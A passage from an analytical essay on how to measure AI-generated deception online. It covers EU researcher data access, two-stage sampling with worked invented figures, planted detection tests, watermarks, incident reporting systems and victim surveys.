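The EU's route to data for vetted researchers has barely started. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team applied on the day the portal opened and learned almost four months later that it had failed five of seven criteria, as it recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the regulator wanted more proof of the team's data security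 and its independence from commercial interests. In Britain, a taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face "significant barriers", according to Gardener's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026).

A right to data also doesn't guarantee a random sample. The European survey asked six platforms for a random sample, and only LinkedIn provided one. Scraping can't fully replace such a sample, because researchers can scrape only what a search or a feed displays.

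Advertising is easier to measure because the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a repository of their advertisements. TikTok has promised to include each advertisement as users saw it and to update its repository within 24 hours (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). Such a repository is a ready-made sampling frame. Regulators can also see how often people viewed the advertisements. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, millions of which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions AI-generated impersonations of public figures but does not estimate their share.

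The main objection to wider access is privacy, and platforms have responded with controlled environments. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reports that TikTok checks every script that civil society researchers run, blocks downloads and releases only aggregated results. The group considers this disproportionate for public posts. These restrictions also make deception harder to measure, because fact-checkers have to open each post and trace its source. A reasonable compromise would let them do this inside the controlled environment and take out only the totals.

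### Sampling for rare cases

Even with full access, someone must decide how many posts to review. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

For a share of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0005², or about 15,000 posts. Only about 15 of them would be deceptive. The European survey reviewed 500 posts per platform and country. At a share of 0.1%, a sample of 500 would more often than not contain no deceptive posts.

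A two-stage design needs fewer reviews. A detector first divides the posts into flagged and unflagged, and people then review a random sample of each group. For example, if a platform supplies a million posts and the detector flags 20,000, people review one sample from those 20,000 and another from the remaining 980,000.

| Invented data | Posts | Reviewed | Confirmed deceptive | Estimated total | 95% range |
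|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 5,400 to 6,600 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 490 | 60 to 1,770 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 302 | 6,490 | about 5,800 to 7,900 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.65%. A simple random sample of 5,000 posts would give a range about twice as wide, from roughly 4,400 to 9,000.

The unflagged posts contribute less than 8% of the estimated total but most of its uncertainty. Each confirmed case represents 20 posts in the flagged group and 245 in the unflagged group, so finding three unflagged cases instead of two would raise the estimate by 245. Reviewing all 20,000 flagged posts would take 19,000 more reviews and would not narrow the range for the unflagged group. Even if the reviewers had found no cases among the unflagged posts they checked, there could still have been about 900 in that group.

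This design corrects the detector's errors but not the reviewers'. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in 2,000 innocent posts, they will on average produce two false cases among the 4,000 unflagged posts, which would account for the entire estimate of 490. A second person should therefore thoroughly investigate every case they confirm among the unflagged posts, which takes little work because there are so few. Cases that reviewers fail to recognise are a harder problem, because the data contain no sign of them.

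### Planted tests

Researchers can measure what people miss by planting fakes and counting how many are noticed. This estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that a case gets counted, which is unknown for almost every count of AI deception. In a test summarised by Indicator, psychologists submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to markers at the University of Reading. The markers flagged four, so they missed 94%. A count of suspected AI scripts there would have needed multiplying by about 16 to estimate the true number.

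Indicator has run a similar test on social media platforms, which have promised to label AI content. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images or video, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. For a second audit in March 2026, which it reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, it posted more than 200 more items. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

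An estimate that Instagram hosts seven AI images for every one it labels would be unreliable. With only 105 images, chance alone means that the labelling rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, and the multiplier anywhere from 4.5 to 11. The rate also depends on which tool made the image. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the second audit that came from OpenAI's models, while some images from Meta's generator got a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube (IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*). Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, but someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that leaves no mark, so the platforms probably miss more deceptive images than these rates suggest.

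Over several months in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments to r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some were written in the voice of invented characters, including a trauma counsellor. The experiment was not designed to test detection, but the forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. Some readers may have had suspicions they did not share, but a count based on moderators' reports would have missed the whole operation.

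The moderators objected that the researchers had deceived people and experimented on them without consent, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every planted test. Fact-checkers can agree in advance that some of the posts in their queue will be fakes, without knowing which ones, and the public never sees the fakes. This would measure whether a reviewer recognises a fake, but not whether a user would report it or a journalist would write about it.

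### Watermarks and content credentials

Marks added when content is created would spare reviewers some of this work. Content Credentials are signed records, stored with a file, of which tool made it and how people edited it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or text itself.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can strip stored data from a file and that platforms may lose it when they re-encode an upload. The Washington Post uploaded a video with Content Credentials to several platforms, and none kept the data. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Watermarks can be more durable. Guan and colleagues tested five kinds, and those spread across the image as faint noise survived blurring well.

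A verified mark is good evidence that a particular tool made a file. The number of marked files is therefore a minimum for AI-generated content, but not for deception, since most marked files are harmless. A missing mark shows very little, because people can run open-source generators on their own computers without adding one. Marks also don't help when the deception is in the caption. In an example from Guan and colleagues, someone posts a harmless AI-generated street scene with the words "I know your address", and only the combination is threatening.

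Labels that rely on people to disclose their AI use capture even less of it. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that the detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media. Only two of those files disclosed it. Resemble used its own detector, which could have produced every flag by mistake if it wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary files. But even if half the flags were wrong, only about 0.1% of the files that did contain AI media would have disclosed it.

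Laws are beginning to require that AI content be marked or disclosed. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, required companies that provide generators to mark their output in machine-readable form from 2 August 2026, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them from the same date. In 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the marks, so content from late 2026 may still include plenty of unmarked output from well-known tools. Neither rule requires platforms to show users a label. By November 2026, disclosure labels were mandatory for some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York (Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*). If people comply with these laws, the number of marked files will rise sharply even if people make no more AI content than before.

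Guan and colleagues propose embedding a signed code in images that identifies the user. Investigators would decode it only if software flagged the image and its text as harmful. This would help trace a covert campaign, but it could also expose an anonymous dissident who drew a cartoon of a minister. A mark that identifies only the tool is enough for counting.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reveal new kinds of deception that nobody has thought to look for. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguish three ways of collecting them:

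- Mandatory: the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- Voluntary: an agency or professional body invites individuals and groups to report, under clear guidelines.
- Citizen: members of the public, journalists and watchdogs send in cases, as they do for the AI Incident Database.

Each kind of incident reporting has gaps when used alone. Mandatory reporting covers only the incidents that the law defines, while voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a standard set of details for every report and an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases.

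Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and reached a similar conclusion about using several channels. In their most encouraging example, an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Reporting of AI deception is unlikely to be as complete, because a pilot who hits a bird, unlike the target of a good voice clone, usually knows what has happened.

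Wei and Heim also found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because people don't volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, describes the same problem for companies, whose written records of harms could become evidence against them in court. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and governments to begin with security incidents, where reporting is already well established and politically easier.

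This advice is realistic, but at first it would do little to help measure deception. A scammer who uses a faked voice to persuade a grandmother to send money doesn't exploit a security flaw in an AI system, so a security register probably wouldn't include the case.

The laws in force would miss most such cases too. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to the authorities only for the most serious or safety-critical incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of incidents and set up federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. All these rules focus on AI companies, which often can't tell what happens to their output. Banks and telephone companies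 would be better placed to report fraud, because they see the payment or the call.

### A recurring victim survey

Samples from online platforms don't include phone calls, so counting the victims of cloned voices requires surveying people. Britain and the United States already run large official household surveys about crime, which have included questions about fraud. A government could use such a survey to ask the same questions every year, starting with whether anyone had tricked the respondent out of money and mentioning AI only later.

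Gallup's figures imply that about 0.7% of American adults lost money in 2025 to a scam they thought involved AI (5.8% × 12%). A survey needs about 6,600 respondents to estimate a share of that size to within 0.2 percentage points. It would need at least 15,000 in each of the two years to distinguish between chance and a rise from 0.7% to 0.9%.

To remove mistaken answers, investigators should examine messages, recordings and bank records for every reported case, with the respondent's permission. In the earlier invented survey of 10,000 people, 100 real victims and 297 mistaken respondents produced a measured rate of about 4%, when the true rate was 1%. If investigators confirmed 90 of the victims and wrongly confirmed 15 of the mistaken respondents, the measured rate would fall to 1.05%. This would require only 397 follow-up interviews.

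The investigators often wouldn't be able to tell whether a scammer had used AI, because few people record their calls. The published results should list these cases separately instead of dividing them between "yes" and "no". The survey would also miss people who don't know they were deceived. Checking a small random sample of people who reported nothing would find some of them, in the same way as reviewing unflagged posts. But that means asking people with no complaint to let the government read their messages, and many would refuse. If those who refused differed from those who agreed, the results would again be biased.

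### How the parts correct one another

Each method can supply information that another lacks. In the two-stage example, reviewers estimated that 6,490 posts were deceptive. If a planted test showed that they recognise 70% of deceptive posts, the corrected estimate would be 6,490 ÷ 0.7, or about 9,300. This correction works only if the planted fakes are about as hard to recognise as real ones. Incident reports help test designers match that difficulty by showing what deceivers currently produce, and files with verified marks provide extra test cases without planting. The survey covers private calls and messages, while platform samples include deceptions that their targets never noticed.

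Combining methods also makes cheating easier to detect. A platform could remove embarrassing posts before handing over its "random" sample, but researchers can check the sample against posts they have scraped independently. If they have scraped 20,000 misleading posts and the platform promises a 1% sample of everything, about 200 of those posts should be in the sample. If only 120 are, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The Commission's ruling on scraping is therefore useful even to researchers who receive official data.

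Deceivers can also adapt, for example by revising their posts until a known detector no longer flags them. Researchers could keep the detector secret while they collect data, then publish it so outsiders can check the work. The random sample of unflagged posts gives further protection, because it can still include posts that fool the detector.

Human review would be the largest running cost. If a review takes five minutes, one person needs about ten weeks to review 5,000 posts. Repeating the two-stage design for six platforms in all 27 EU countries would require 810,000 reviews, or about 40 full-time reviewers for a year. If every review took half an hour, as checking a video's origin easily can, it would require about 240. Language models could do some of the initial labelling, but people would still have to check a random sample of their decisions. Regulators could also cover a third of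 the countries each year, but they would then need three years to see a change in any one country.
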